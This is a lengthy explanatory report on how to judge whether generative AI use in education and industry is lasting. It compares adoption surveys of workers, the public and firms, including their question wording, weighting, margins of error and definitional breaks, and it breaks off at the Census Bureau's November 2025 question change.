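# Whether generative AI use in education and industry has become permanent, and what adoption surveys show

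## Deciding what would count as permanent use

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio, video or code in response to prompts, the instructions a user types or speaks. It reached a mass audience through ChatGPT, a chatbot the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com editors, 2025) describes as a program that learns from vast amounts of text to read, write and converse. OpenAI (2022) offered ChatGPT free as a research preview, asked for feedback, and warned that it sometimes gave "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers".

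Four years later, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in December 2026 by the Chinese technology site DoNews in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. In February, OpenAI had put the weekly figure at 900 million. In the United States, 62% of people surveyed in May 2026 said they used generative AI in their personal or working lives, according to *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's running tracker of adoption surveys.

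Whether such use will last matters most urgently to universities, which have to decide now how to examine students. After a regulator flagged assessments in the sector as "not fit for purpose", Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) carried a provost's case against returning to exam halls. Firms face a similar decision when they train staff or rewrite procedures around a chatbot, since that effort is wasted if staff stop using it. Governments have to decide where to put public money. The JPMorganChase Institute's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) suggests investment in digital skills training to spread the benefits of AI, and such spending makes more sense if the technology lasts.

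### Four claims inside "here to stay"

People who say that generative AI is here to stay may mean that the technology will remain available, that a particular product will last, that the share of people or firms using it will not fall, or that people will reorganise work and study around it. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

A list of closed AI products is poor evidence that use is fading, because the technology remains available. OpenAI launched an app for its video generator Sora on 30 September 2025, and the company's launch post, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), now carries a notice that the product has been unavailable since 26 April 2026. People could still make AI video. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* describes the closure as part of a wider cut to "side projects" that used a lot of computing power, and adds that the rivals xAI and Google kept going.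 Wallstreetcn's *上线只活了180天，AI应用层的泡沫被戳破了* lists several AI products that closed in the first half of 2026, including Yupp.ai, a site for comparing models that had gathered 1.3 million users in under a year. The same article cites data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower showing that downloads of generative AI apps doubled in 2025, to 3.8 billion.

Use of generative AI could also fall while the tools remain available. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker includes answers that senior executives in seven countries gave between May and July 2026. Firms in most of those countries expected to use generative AI less in future, with American, British and German firms expecting the largest declines. These firms expected to use other kinds of AI more, and their forecasts may be wrong.

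Many people can also use AI even when their work has hardly changed. JPMorganChase cites a survey by the software company Thryv in which reported AI use among small businesses rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2025, but more than half of the adopters were still testing and exploring.

Reorganisation might outlast the AI use that prompted it. Deans are experimenting with new forms of assessment to keep students from what Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026) calls AI-induced "cognitive surrender". A school that has trained its examiners and rebuilt its timetable for oral defences could well keep them even if its students stopped using chatbots.

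### What to count

An adoption rate is the share of a stated population that reports or shows use, by a stated definition and over a stated period. The rate depends heavily on whether the definition covers ever-use, meaning at least one use, or current use, meaning use in a recent period such as the last two weeks. Intensity is how often, for how many hours or for how many tasks people use the technology. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that nearly 90% of American users of generative AI use it every week, but only a quarter use it every day. If the 62% adoption figure and the daily figure describe the same population, about 15 or 16% of that population uses the technology daily.

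Changes in current use depend on the entry rate, which is the share of non-users who start in a given period, and the exit rate, which is the share of users who stop. Exit is hard to identify because people rarely announce that they have stopped. Ng (2018), in a dissertation on discontinuance, notes that the length of inactivity used to separate a pause from a permanent stop is arbitrary. A student who uses ChatGPT in term time but not over the summer would count as having quit under a one-month rule but not under a six-month rule.

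In an invented population of 1,000 workers, 400 use generative AI and no one has yet stopped using it. Each year, 10% of the non-users start and 25% of the users stop. For simplicity, everyone who starts is trying it for the first time.

| Year | Started | Stopped | Current users | Have ever used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 400 | 400 |
| 1 | 60 | 100 | 360 | 460 |
| 2 | 64 | 90 | 334 | 524 |
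| 3 | 67 | 84 | 317 | 591 |

Over three years, the share of people who have ever used the technology rises from 40% to 59%, while the share currently using it falls from 40% to 32%. Current use levels off when as many people start as stop, so the ceiling of an adoption curve depends on the exit rate as well as the entry rate. If *u* is the share using, *e* the entry rate and *x* the exit rate, use levels off when *e*(1 − *u*) = *xu*, or *u* = *e*/(*e* + *x*). Here that level is 0.10/0.35, or about 29%. Halving the exit rate would raise it to 44% with the same entry rate.

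JPMorganChase builds the difference between ever-use and current use into its vocabulary. Its researchers looked for payments to AI services in the bank accounts of 4.6 million small firms between 2019 and 2025. They call a firm an adopter if it has ever paid for such a service, and a user if it pays for one in the period under study. Under their rule, "once a business becomes an adopter, it always counts as one". Suppose that every one of these firms cancelled its AI subscriptions tomorrow. The number of users would drop to zero and the number of adopters would stay where it was, so a cumulative count of this kind cannot test permanence. (The published rate could still slip as adopters close and new firms open, but that would have nothing to do with anyone giving up AI.)

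The researchers put their cumulative rate at 17.7% at the end of 2025 and call it comparable to the 17.8% in a US Census Bureau survey. The match is weaker support than it looks, because the two rates measure different things. The Census survey covers recent use. The bank's figure is raised by including any firm that paid once in 2020 and then stopped, and lowered by leaving out firms that use only free tools. These errors can offset each other and produce a similar rate.

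### The S-curve and the people who leave it

In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1983), the standard account of how new things spread, the American communication scholar Everett Rogers describes adoption as an S-shaped curve. The curve stays low while a few venturesome people adopt, then climbs steeply as more people adopt in each period. It levels off when few people are left who have not adopted, and the process ends. The curve is steeper for innovations that spread faster.

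Rogers draws this curve by adding up everyone who has adopted so far. Like the bank's count of adopters, it can level off but cannot fall. A curve that levels off at 60% shows that 60% adopted the technology, but not how many still use it.

Rogers called the missing part discontinuance, "a decision to reject an innovation after having previously adopted it", and thought it surprisingly common. One study he cites, of farmers across Wisconsin, found that about as many people dropped an innovation in a given year as adopted one for the first time, which is the balance point in the arithmetic above. He separates replacement, where people leave an innovation for a better one, as they left slide rules for pocket calculators, from disenchantment, where they quit because it disappoints them. The distinction matters for counting because a student who moves from ChatGPT to Google's Gemini has changed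 products but still uses generative AI, while one who goes back to writing unaided has stopped using it.

Late adopters quit more often. In another study that Rogers reports, the share of Ohio farmers who discontinued rose from 14% among the earliest adopters to 40% among the last. If generative AI follows that pattern, good retention among the enthusiasts of 2023 would overstate how many of the people joining in 2026 will stay. But Rogers also found that innovations that spread fast, as generative AI has, tend to have low rates of discontinuance, presumably because the advantages that attract people also keep them.

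Most of this evidence comes from farms, where adopting an innovation could mean spending real money. Digital services are easier to drop. Vrain, Wilson and Andrews (2022), in *The discontinuance of low carbon digital products and services*, surveyed 995 British consumers in 2019 and again in 2020 about 16 innovations such as food-waste apps and smart heating controls. People gave up services more readily than products. Drawing on earlier work, the researchers suggest this is because subscribers have sunk little money into a service. People also tended to quit when a service performed worse than they had expected. None of the 16 was a chatbot, so the finding applies to chatbots only by analogy, but the analogy is fairly close because anyone can start using ChatGPT for free and stop without losing money. Vrain and colleagues add that researchers have studied the decision to adopt far more than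 what happens afterwards. In an early exception from the first years of the commercial internet, *Understanding Post-Adoption Behavior in the Context of Online Services*, Parthasarathy and Bhattacherjee (1998) surveyed users of online services and found that they could tell likely quitters from those who would continue.

People sometimes have to stop using a technology because it is banned, even if it was widely adopted. For his doctoral research in 1954, Rogers interviewed 148 Iowa farmers about new agricultural chemicals. Experts had recommended the chemicals, and most of the farmers had accepted the advice. One man had refused all the chemicals because, he said, they killed the earthworms and songbirds in his fields, and Rogers classed him as a laggard. In 1972 the US government banned the insecticide DDT, and bans on several of the chemicals in Rogers's study followed. By 1983 Rogers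 was calling the same farmer a "superinnovator" in organic farming.

### Four tests

Permanent use is use that continues at a substantial level after novelty, introductory prices and special encouragement have gone. No natural threshold defines "substantial", so anyone who applies the definition should choose a figure before looking at the data, such as three-quarters of the highest share recorded so far. Four tests follow from the definition, and each needs a result that would count as failure.

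Current use should not be falling across independent measures, meaning measures that go wrong for different reasons. Level use passes this test, because growth stops once everyone inclined to use the technology already does. Use would fail the test if most of the available measures declined for a year or more with their questions unchanged, so that holidays and sampling noise could not explain the fall. One falling series is not enough. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab currently shows three American surveys of use at work. The one by the economist Jonathan Hartley and colleagues has turned down, while those by Gallup and by Bick, Blandin and Deming are still rising towards 50%. These surveys could share an error because all three rely on people's own reports, and people may not think of AI inside a spelling checker or a word processor as generative AI. Reported use could therefore fall because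 the technology had been built into other software. Payment or usage records would help to catch that mistake.

For use to count as permanent, people who start using the technology should keep using it. The total number of users can hold steady despite heavy turnover, as long as newcomers replace the people who leave, but it will drop when the newcomers run out. Tracking people who started at the same time shows whether they stay. If 100 people start in January and 60 still use the technology after six months, 55 after a year and 54 after two years, the losses came early and a core remains. If the figures are 60, 40 and 25, the group is still shrinking and the test fails, whatever the total. Continued use is also ambiguous evidence when it is not voluntary. In *Fad, Fraud, or Future?*, a qualitative study of ChatGPT, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found ambivalence alongside acceptance and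 resistance, and listed mandatory versus voluntary use among the tensions in how people relate to it. An ambivalent employee whose manager requires the tool will look like a loyal user in the data until the requirement ends.

For use to count as permanent, it should deepen, and schools and firms should come to depend on it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that use has grown more frequent and spread to more kinds of task, but the figures cover only individual plans and come from the seller. Average use also rises when light users quit, even if nobody who remains has changed, so the comparison has to follow the same people and include those who quit. Dependence differs from frequency. Somebody may ask a chatbot for recipes every day and lose little if it vanished, whereas a firm that runs its customer service through one would have to rehire and retrain. The test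 fails if the same users do no more with the technology after several years than they did at the start, and schools and firms could drop it without rebuilding anything.

Finally, use should survive a change in price, rules or opinion. This is the hardest test to run because it requires such a change to happen. Going by the December figures, only about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays, so nobody yet knows how the great majority would respond to a price. Use would fail the test if it fell after free access ended, a university or regulator restricted it, or public opinion turned against it, unless it later recovered. Where no such change has happened, the result should be recorded as missing rather than as a pass. Rogers's 1954 interviews with farmers covered the cattle-feed additive DES, but their answers could not have shown that the government would later ban it.

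## Measuring use among workers and the public

Most evidence on current use comes from surveys that question a few thousand people to estimate what millions do. One of the most detailed in the United States is the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), an online survey of adults aged 18 to 64. It has run since 2020 and first included questions on generative AI in August 2024, according to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026).

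### From a few thousand answers to a national rate

Few surveys of AI use draw names at random from a list of the whole population, because random samples are slow and expensive to collect. For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming recruited respondents through Qualtrics, a survey company whose panel of about 15 million people is not a random sample of Americans. Qualtrics targets its invitations so that respondents resemble the population in gender, age, education, income and several other traits. It drops people who finish in less than half the typical time or who will not promise to give their best answers. Its staff then remove responses that look suspicious, usually around 10% of the total. The November 2024 survey collected 5,329 responses.

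Even a sample built this way differs from the population. In the 2024 surveys, 33% of respondents had no education beyond high school, compared with 37% in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. Researchers correct for such gaps with weights that make answers from under-represented groups count more. For example, if 40% of graduates and 20% of other workers use generative AI, and graduates make up 60% of the sample but only 40% of the workforce, the raw rate is 32% and the weighted rate is 28%. Bick and colleagues adjust their weights repeatedly until the sample matches official figures on many traits at once, including occupation.

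Weights can also make a sample less representative. Bick and colleagues examined another online survey, the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, and found that 76% of the raw sample had jobs, almost exactly the official rate. The weights supplied with the data lowered that to 59%, so the researchers built their own. Weighting by age or education also doesn't help if people who join online panels use more AI than others of the same age and education.

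Sampling adds further error, because a different few thousand people would have given slightly different answers. For a share *p* among *n* people drawn at random, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). In November 2024, 31.0% of 3,697 workers in the RPS used generative AI for their jobs, which gives a margin of about 1.5 percentage points either way. The margin for a change between two surveys is larger, since both estimates are uncertain. The rate was 33.3% in August 2024, and the fall of 2.3 points barely exceeds the 2.2-point margin for the difference. Weighting usually widens these margins, so the fall could well be due to chance.

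### What people are asked, and what they answer

Workers in the RPS answer the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The question sets no recall period, so someone who opens a chatbot once a month can truthfully say yes. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* also gives stricter figures for late 2024, when 27% of workers had used the technology for their jobs at least once in the previous week and 10% had used it every workday.

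The order of the questions also affects measured adoption. Until August 2025, Bick and colleagues first asked people whether they had heard of generative AI, then asked only those who said yes whether they used it. That month they randomly assigned respondents to the old order or a new one, which asked about use first and let non-users give "had not heard of it" as their reason. Under the old order, 79.6% of people said they had heard of generative AI, compared with 88.4% under the new one. Among those who had heard of it, about the same share used it in both groups. The old order had therefore missed some users and understated adoption. The researchers suspect that some people denied having heard of the technology to avoid further questions.

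They then raised their 2024 figures by five to six points to match the new order. *How are Americans using AI*, an article from the American think tank Brookings, quotes the older estimate that 39.6% of adults under 65 used generative AI in late 2024, whereas the revised estimate is 45%. Comparing the old figure with the 61.8% of spring 2026 gives growth of 22 points, about five of which come from the change of method. Statisticians call such a change a break in series, because the figures before and after it are not comparable. The adjustment assumes that the old order lost the same proportion of people in 2024 as in August 2025. That seems reasonable, since in August 2024 79.4% of respondents said they had heard of generative AI, almost the same share as a year later.

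People misreport their use in other ways. Some do not count AI features inside ordinary software, although 15.8% of RPS respondents in late 2024 reported using such features when they could pick them from a list. Employees may hide use that their employer forbids, or exaggerate it where a manager expects it. Some also know little about AI adoption by their organisation. When Gallup, the American polling company, asked employees about it in 2025, 23% chose "don't know". Some of these errors raise the measured rate and others lower it, so no simple correction will remove them. But if they stay constant between surveys, they distort the level far more than the trend.

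### Work use up to August 2026

*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, measures the share of employed adults who use generative AI for their jobs. Their companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, covers all adults aged 18 to 64 and counts anyone who uses it at work or elsewhere. Both series run to spring 2026, and Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* adds the results for August.

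| Quarter | Use for work, % of employed adults | Any use, % of all adults 18–64 |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 33.3 | 44.6 |
| Q4 2024 | 31.0 | 46.3 |
| Q1 2025 | 32.7 | 48.0 |
| Q2 2025 | 35.1 | 51.9 |
| Q3 2025 | 37.4 | 54.5 |
| Q4 2025 | 40.7 | 55.9 |
| Q1 2026 | 43.4 | 57.9 |
| Q2 2026 | 45.2 | 61.8 |
| Q3 2026 | 40.5 | 60.8 |

Work use rose for six straight quarters, then fell 4.7 points in three months, returning to its late-2025 level. If the 2026 surveys included about as many workers as the November 2024 survey, the margin of error on that change is about 2.3 points, or 3.2 if weighting doubles the variance, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported that people spent 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI in May, and that share fell to 5.3% in August. This only weakly confirms the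 drop in work use, because both measures come from the same respondents.

Summer holidays do not explain the fall well either. The survey question is whether people use the technology for their job, not whether they did so last week, and work use did not fall in the two previous Augusts. A change in the sample or questionnaire might be responsible, or workers may really have stopped using the technology for their jobs.

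Use for any purpose fell by only one point, which is within the margin of error. People who give up a chatbot at work may keep it at home, where use is more common. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, puts use outside work at 54.8% in spring 2026, up from 45.9% a year earlier. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports polling by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos, in which the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. This does not contradict the August fall, because heavy use can grow while the number of users at work shrinks. Still, such a steep rise in five months would be more convincing if further polling confirmed it.

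The August figure also makes the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary out of date. The summary describes use in the RPS as still rising towards 50%, which was true up to May. By the test for permanence set out earlier, one bad quarter in one survey is far from a failure, but the RPS no longer shows uninterrupted growth.

### The comparison with the personal computer

In an often-cited comparison, Bick and colleagues measure each technology's adoption from its first mass-market product. They find that workers took up generative AI faster than they had taken up the personal computer (PC), and that use for any purpose grew faster for generative AI than for either the PC or the internet. According to Harvard University's tracker, generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that PCs took. The share of workers using it passed 44% in the RPS in spring 2026, roughly three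 and a half years after ChatGPT's release, which implies that PCs took about ten years.

The start date is debatable and affects the size of generative AI's lead over the PC, but generative AI stays ahead from any plausible date. Software developers could build on GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, from 2020. Counting from then, generative AI took nearly six years to reach 44%, which is still much faster than the PC. The lead would disappear only if the count began in about 2016, before researchers had published the transformer, the design underlying today's chatbots. Starting the PC's count with the Apple II in 1977 instead of IBM's machine in 1981 would widen the lead.

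A more serious problem is that the two technologies faced different barriers to adoption. Firms had to buy PCs, install them and teach people to use them. ChatGPT reached people who already had a computer or phone and an internet connection, and they could try it for free. Its fast adoption reflects those low barriers and is weak evidence that people will keep using it. By August, work use of generative AI had also fallen to 40.5%, below the level used in the comparison.

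### Gallup and the European Central Bank

Gallup's series on AI use at work shows a steeper rise. The share of employees using AI was 21% when the series began in 2023, according to TechSpot's *Use of AI in the workplace triples in two years*, and 52% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* for Gallup. The series covers all AI, not just generative AI, and counts people who use it only a few times a year. In 2026, only 15% of employees used AI daily, and 30%, including those daily users, used it at least a few times a week. The other 22% of employees, about two in five users, used it less often.

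Frequent use has also grown. Gallup found that the share of employees using AI at least a few times a week rose from 11% in 2023 to 19% in 2025 and has since reached 30%, a slightly faster proportional increase than in the headline rate. Daily use rose faster still, from 4% in 2024 to 8% in 2025 and 15% in 2026. The daily figure is a better measure of whether people are coming to rely on AI than the 52% headline rate.

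The European Central Bank (ECB) asks about AI in its Consumer Expectations Survey, which reaches about 20,000 people a month in 11 euro area countries. ECB economists published *AI adoption and the productivity promise* (Sondermann, 2026) in August 2026. It found that 52% of workers used AI for their jobs, up from 41% in 2025 and 26% in 2024, as reported in *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (Cyprus Mail, 2026). The rate was 61% among highly educated workers and 37% among those with less education.

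On 27 November the bank published *AI, jobs and prices* (Meyer, 2026), with a new headline figure of 44%. The new figure covers only people who use AI at least weekly, while the 52% reported three months earlier includes less frequent users, as Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026) points out. The difference is therefore not evidence that use fell. About 18% of workers used AI daily. Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses* dates the weekly and daily figures to the August round of the survey.

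Who is surveyed can affect adoption figures as much as the frequency of use being measured. ING's *AI monthly* (2026), a bank's research note, cites a 2025 European Union survey in which just over a third of internet users in the euro area used generative AI tools for any purpose. In the same year, the ECB found that 41% of workers used AI at work. The ECB's figure leaves out retired people and others without jobs, who probably use AI less than workers do, and it covers all kinds of AI, not only generative AI.

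### The survey that found a plateau

One American survey shows a different trend from the others. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, questioned 25,146 people in six quarterly rounds from December 2024 to March 2026. They copied several questions word for word from the RPS, including "Do you use generative AI for your job?" Work use reached about 30% by the end of March 2025, rose to the mid-to-high 30s and levelled off there in the second half of the year. They also mention a slight decline towards the end.

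Earlier versions of the paper gave different figures, with work use at 43% to 46% in the spring and summer of 2025. The July 2026 version does not explain the change. With around 4,200 people in each round, chance accounts for less than two points, so the researchers must have calculated the rate differently.

New weights are an obvious possible reason for the drop, but weighting by education could not explain all of it. In this survey, graduates use generative AI at about twice the rate of other workers. If 43% of workers are graduates, an overall rate of 30% implies about 42% among graduates and 21% among the rest. Even a sample made up entirely of graduates would then have a rate below the old figure.

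It is more likely that the researchers changed the group they divided by. Roughly 7,500 of the 25,146 respondents, or 30%, used generative AI at work. If two of six equally large rounds had been at 45%, the other four would have averaged 22%, well below the 30.1% that the researchers recorded in December 2024. The older figures were probably shares of a smaller group, such as only people with jobs or only people who had heard of generative AI. The July version may still reflect those figures where it compares countries in 2025, since it puts the United States at about 40% or more.

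The revision also affects charts published by others. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports a decrease in this survey, citing the January 2026 version of the paper. Some of that decrease may come from high mid-2025 figures that the researchers have since replaced.

Even the revised figures are below those of the RPS, and the questionnaire probably explains most of the gap. Hartley and colleagues first ask whether people have heard of generative AI and end the survey for anyone who says no. Bick and colleagues found that asking this question first lowers reported use. In their experiment, awareness was 11% higher without the opening question (88.4 / 79.6 = 1.11), and use rose in proportion. Raising the Hartley figures by the same factor gives 33% for early 2025, against 32.7% in the RPS, and between 39% and 42% for the end of the year, against 40.7%. The correction is rough, because saying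 no ends the Hartley survey but only skips some questions in Bick and colleagues' survey, but it removes nearly all of the difference in level.

The difference in trend is harder to explain. The opening question appeared in every round, so it should have lowered all the results about equally. The difference in age range doesn't explain it either. Hartley and colleagues include workers over 65, whom the RPS excludes. If one worker in 14 were that old and none of them used AI, a rate of 40% among the others would fall only to 37% overall. The share of older workers also barely changes within a year.

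The two teams use different panels. Hartley and colleagues describe their sample as a random draw, but they drew it from the panel company Dynata, so it is random only among people who had signed up to answer surveys. They ran the questionnaire through the firm IncQuery. In December 2024, Bick and colleagues added some of their questions to another IncQuery survey and applied weights much like those of the RPS. The results were close, with 34.1% of respondents using ChatGPT, against 32.3% in the RPS, and 19.4% using Google's Gemini, against 19.0%. Using a different supplier did not by itself produce a different answer, at least in 2024.

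Weighting is the most plausible technical explanation. Hartley and colleagues weight by broad groups of age, education and race, whereas the RPS also adjusts for income and occupation. In the Hartley survey, nearly half of workers earning over $200,000 used generative AI, compared with about a fifth of those earning under $50,000. If one round included more managers or high earners than the next, the measured rate would fall even if nobody had changed their habits. Uneven samples could therefore make a steady rise look like a jump followed by a plateau.

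The plateau could also be real. Hartley and colleagues point out that Google searches for "ChatGPT" and "Gemini" declined at around the same time, but searches are a doubtful guide because regular users can open the app or a bookmark instead. Gallup's and the RPS's figures both kept rising into the second quarter of 2026, so until the summer the evidence was mostly against a plateau. The RPS's August result makes a plateau more believable, because work use was no higher than nine months earlier. If the next quarterly results return to 45% or more, August will look like an odd sample, but if they stay near 40%, Hartley and colleagues may have noticed the plateau early.

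### How to read a survey figure

*Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 28% of US employees use AI at least weekly, according to a study that Gallup helped to run. The ECB's figure for weekly use is 44%. These two figures alone don't establish that European workers are far ahead of American ones.

1. **Find out who answered.** Both figures cover people with jobs, so the comparison survives this check. It would not if one of them covered all adults.
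2. **Read the question.** Both concern "AI", which is wider than generative AI. The place of the question matters as well, because an opening question about awareness can remove a tenth of the users.
3. **Check how often people must use AI to count.** Here it is weekly in both cases. Gallup's 52% would be the wrong figure to set beside the ECB's 44%, as it includes people who use AI a few times a year.
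4. **Look at how the researchers found and weighted their sample.** Different methods can move a rate by several points. Gallup's own surveys differ a little: one has 28% of employees using AI at least weekly, and another has 30% using it a few times a week or more, although the weekly group ought to be the larger.
5. **Look for a comparison made with a single questionnaire.** Hartley and colleagues asked similar questions in several countries in 2025 and found under 25% of workers using generative AI in Italy, against about 40% in the United States. Differences in method are therefore a likelier explanation for the ECB's higher figure than a European lead.
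6. **For a change over time, confirm that the method stayed the same, then compare the change with its margin of error.** With about 3,700 workers in each round, a movement of less than two or three points may be noise. A larger one still needs a second round, or an independent survey, to confirm it.

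## Measuring use by firms

The US Census Bureau estimated that about 18% of American firms used AI at the end of 2025, while a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives produced an estimate of 78%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board staff note, compares the two. They cover nearly the same weeks but weight firms differently. The Census Bureau's rate is firm-weighted, so a café with three staff counts as much as a supermarket chain with 300,000. The Atlanta Fed's rate is employment-weighted, so it estimates the share of employees whose firm uses AI, including those who never use it themselves. Both rates cover all AI, not just generative AI.

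### How the two surveys work

The Census Bureau's figure comes from its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which covers American employers of every size outside farming. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) describes how the bureau splits a sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six panels and questions one panel every two weeks, so that it reaches each firm every 12 weeks for a year. In late 2025, the bureau asked whether each business had used AI in the last two weeks "in any of its business functions", and respondents could answer yes, no or "do not know".

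About 20,000 firms replied to each survey, enough that chance moves the estimated national rate by only about half a percentage point either way. The bigger risk is that most firms don't reply. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of around 10% between November 2025 and February 2026, when the bureau asked extra questions on AI. If firms that use AI were more likely than others to fill in an online form, or less likely because they were busier, the estimated rate would be wrong however many firms replied.

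The Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU) is a much smaller monthly survey of senior executives. It first included questions on AI in November 2025, and 1,032 executives answered them. They saw a list of seven kinds of technology, including autonomous vehicles, robotics, visual content creation, text generation with large language models, machine learning for processing data or images, and a final "other" category. A firm that used any of them counted as an AI user.

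Firms with fewer than 50 employees supplied 90% of BTOS replies but only 38% of those in the SBU. Firms with 250 or more employees supplied 2% of BTOS replies and 27% of those in the SBU. The Atlanta Fed has good reason to favour large firms in the SBU, because they employ more than half of the workforce but make up less than 1% of all firms. If the survey's 1,032 replies had matched the mix of firm sizes in America, only about nine would have come from large firms.

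### How much weighting explains

The example below uses the actual distribution of American firms and employment, as Allen reports it, with invented rates of use. The firm-weighted rate is the sum of each group's rate multiplied by its share of firms. The employment-weighted rate is calculated the same way, using each group's share of employment.

| Employees | % of firms | % of employment | Assumed rate of use, % | Points added, firm-weighted | Points added, employment-weighted |
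|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95 | 26.6 | 17 | 16.2 | 4.5 |
| 50–99 | 2.6 | 7.6 | 25 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 100–249 | 1.5 | 9.7 | 32 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| 250 or more | 0.9 | 56.2 | 37 | 0.3 | 20.8 |
| All firms | 100 | 100 | – | about 18 | about 30 |

The same firms, with the same behavior, can have a usage rate of 18% or 30%, depending on how the rate is calculated. Large firms account for almost none of the 18% figure but two-thirds of the 30% figure.

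The real results are close to these. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives a firm-weighted rate of 18% and an employment-weighted rate of 32% for November 2025 to January 2026. The real employment-weighted rate can exceed the invented one partly because the top size group includes both firms of 300 people and firms of 300,000. Employment weighting also gives the largest firms more influence within that group, and they use AI more. In information, finance and professional services, the paper puts use among very large firms at 50–60%, or 60–70% when weighted by employment.

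Weighting therefore accounts for about 14 points of the 60-point gap between the two surveys. No other weighting could raise the Census average to 78%, because even the largest firms in those three sectors are below that level.

A second calculation gives a similar answer. The Atlanta Fed also publishes a rate that counts each responding firm equally, 69.4%. The calculation assumes that firms with fewer than 250 employees use AI at one rate, *s*, and larger firms at another, *l*. Smaller firms were 72.6% of respondents and provide 43.9% of American employment, so 0.726*s* + 0.274*l* = 69.4 and 0.439*s* + 0.562*l* = 78. This gives roughly 61% for smaller firms and 91% for larger ones. Since 99% of American firms are in the smaller group, a rate that counted every firm once would be about 62%. That is 16 points below the published 78%, but more than three times the Census figure.

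This calculation is rough because it assumes that the Atlanta Fed's weights match national employment and that firm size matters only at one threshold. Still, both methods suggest that weighting explains about a quarter of the gap. Allen thought that differences in the samples and in what each survey counts were probably the biggest source of variation. He wrote a month before the Census Bureau's economists released their employment-weighted rate. With that rate, 46 percentage points of the gap remain to be explained by factors other than weighting.

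### Where the rest of the gap comes from

Some of it comes from the list of technologies. People recognise things on a list that they would not recall unprompted, and an executive may tick "robotics" for a welding arm or "visual content creation" for design software without thinking of either as AI. The SBU's employment-weighted rate was 54% for large language models alone. The other 24 points come from firms that reported another technology on the list but no language models.

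The Census Bureau's two-week limit probably matters too. A firm that uses AI only for its quarterly forecast would truthfully answer no most of the time, but an executive could reasonably call it a current user.

Respondents also differ in how much use they think is worth reporting. The Census Bureau originally wanted to capture significant use and leave out simple tasks "like drafting emails", according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Allen suspects that respondents still read the question that way, even though the bureau has broadened it. Answers to extra questions asked in winter 2025–26 support his suspicion. In those answers, 23% of firms said their workers used AI in work-related tasks, while 18% reported using it in a business function. Weighted by employment, the figures were 41% and 32%. Some firms evidently have staff who use AI but do not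 regard the business as using it.

Even the 41% looks low, because 40.7% of workers in the RPS used generative AI for their jobs in late 2025. Each of them works somewhere with at least one AI user, so the share of employees at such firms should be well above the share who use AI themselves, unless nearly everyone at those firms uses it. The RPS includes self-employed people and government workers, whom the Census survey leaves out, but they would have to use AI far more than other workers to explain why the two figures are so close. More likely, the people who fill in the Census form miss some of their colleagues' AI use, or workers in the RPS overstate their own.

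Survey respondents may also not know whether their firms use AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, argue that senior executives are best placed to describe their own firms. Someone who knows less may fill in a Census form. But in late 2025 only 10–11% of Census respondents chose "do not know", so even if all of their firms used AI, the firm-weighted rate would have reached only about 29%. This estimate doesn't account for respondents who wrongly answered "no". Allen doubts that use by employees without their managers' knowledge still matters much, because executives now report such high rates. That is a good argument about the executives in the SBU, but it doesn't show that Census respondents know whether their colleagues use AI.

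Executives may also feel pressure to say that their firm uses AI, because investors and boards want to hear it. Allen suggests that this pressure could lead senior leaders to overstate use. The evidence for this is thin. He points to Yotzov and colleagues' finding that executives expect larger productivity gains than workers do, but optimism about the future doesn't mean that people misreport the present. In the same study, about nine in ten executives said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity over the past three years, which is evidence against exaggeration.

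Differences in what counts as use have the best support of these explanations, because the Census Bureau's own results shifted a lot when it changed the question. Allen recommends the BTOS for estimating the share of businesses that use AI, and treats the SBU as an upper bound on how many workers have access to it. That seems right, though the BTOS rate is probably too low if casual use by staff is counted.

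### The break of November 2025

The Census Bureau first asked firms about AI in September 2023. Until November 2025, it asked whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services", so a bakery that used ChatGPT only to write its advertisements could answer no. From 17 November 2025, the bureau asked about use in "any of its business functions", which would include advertising.

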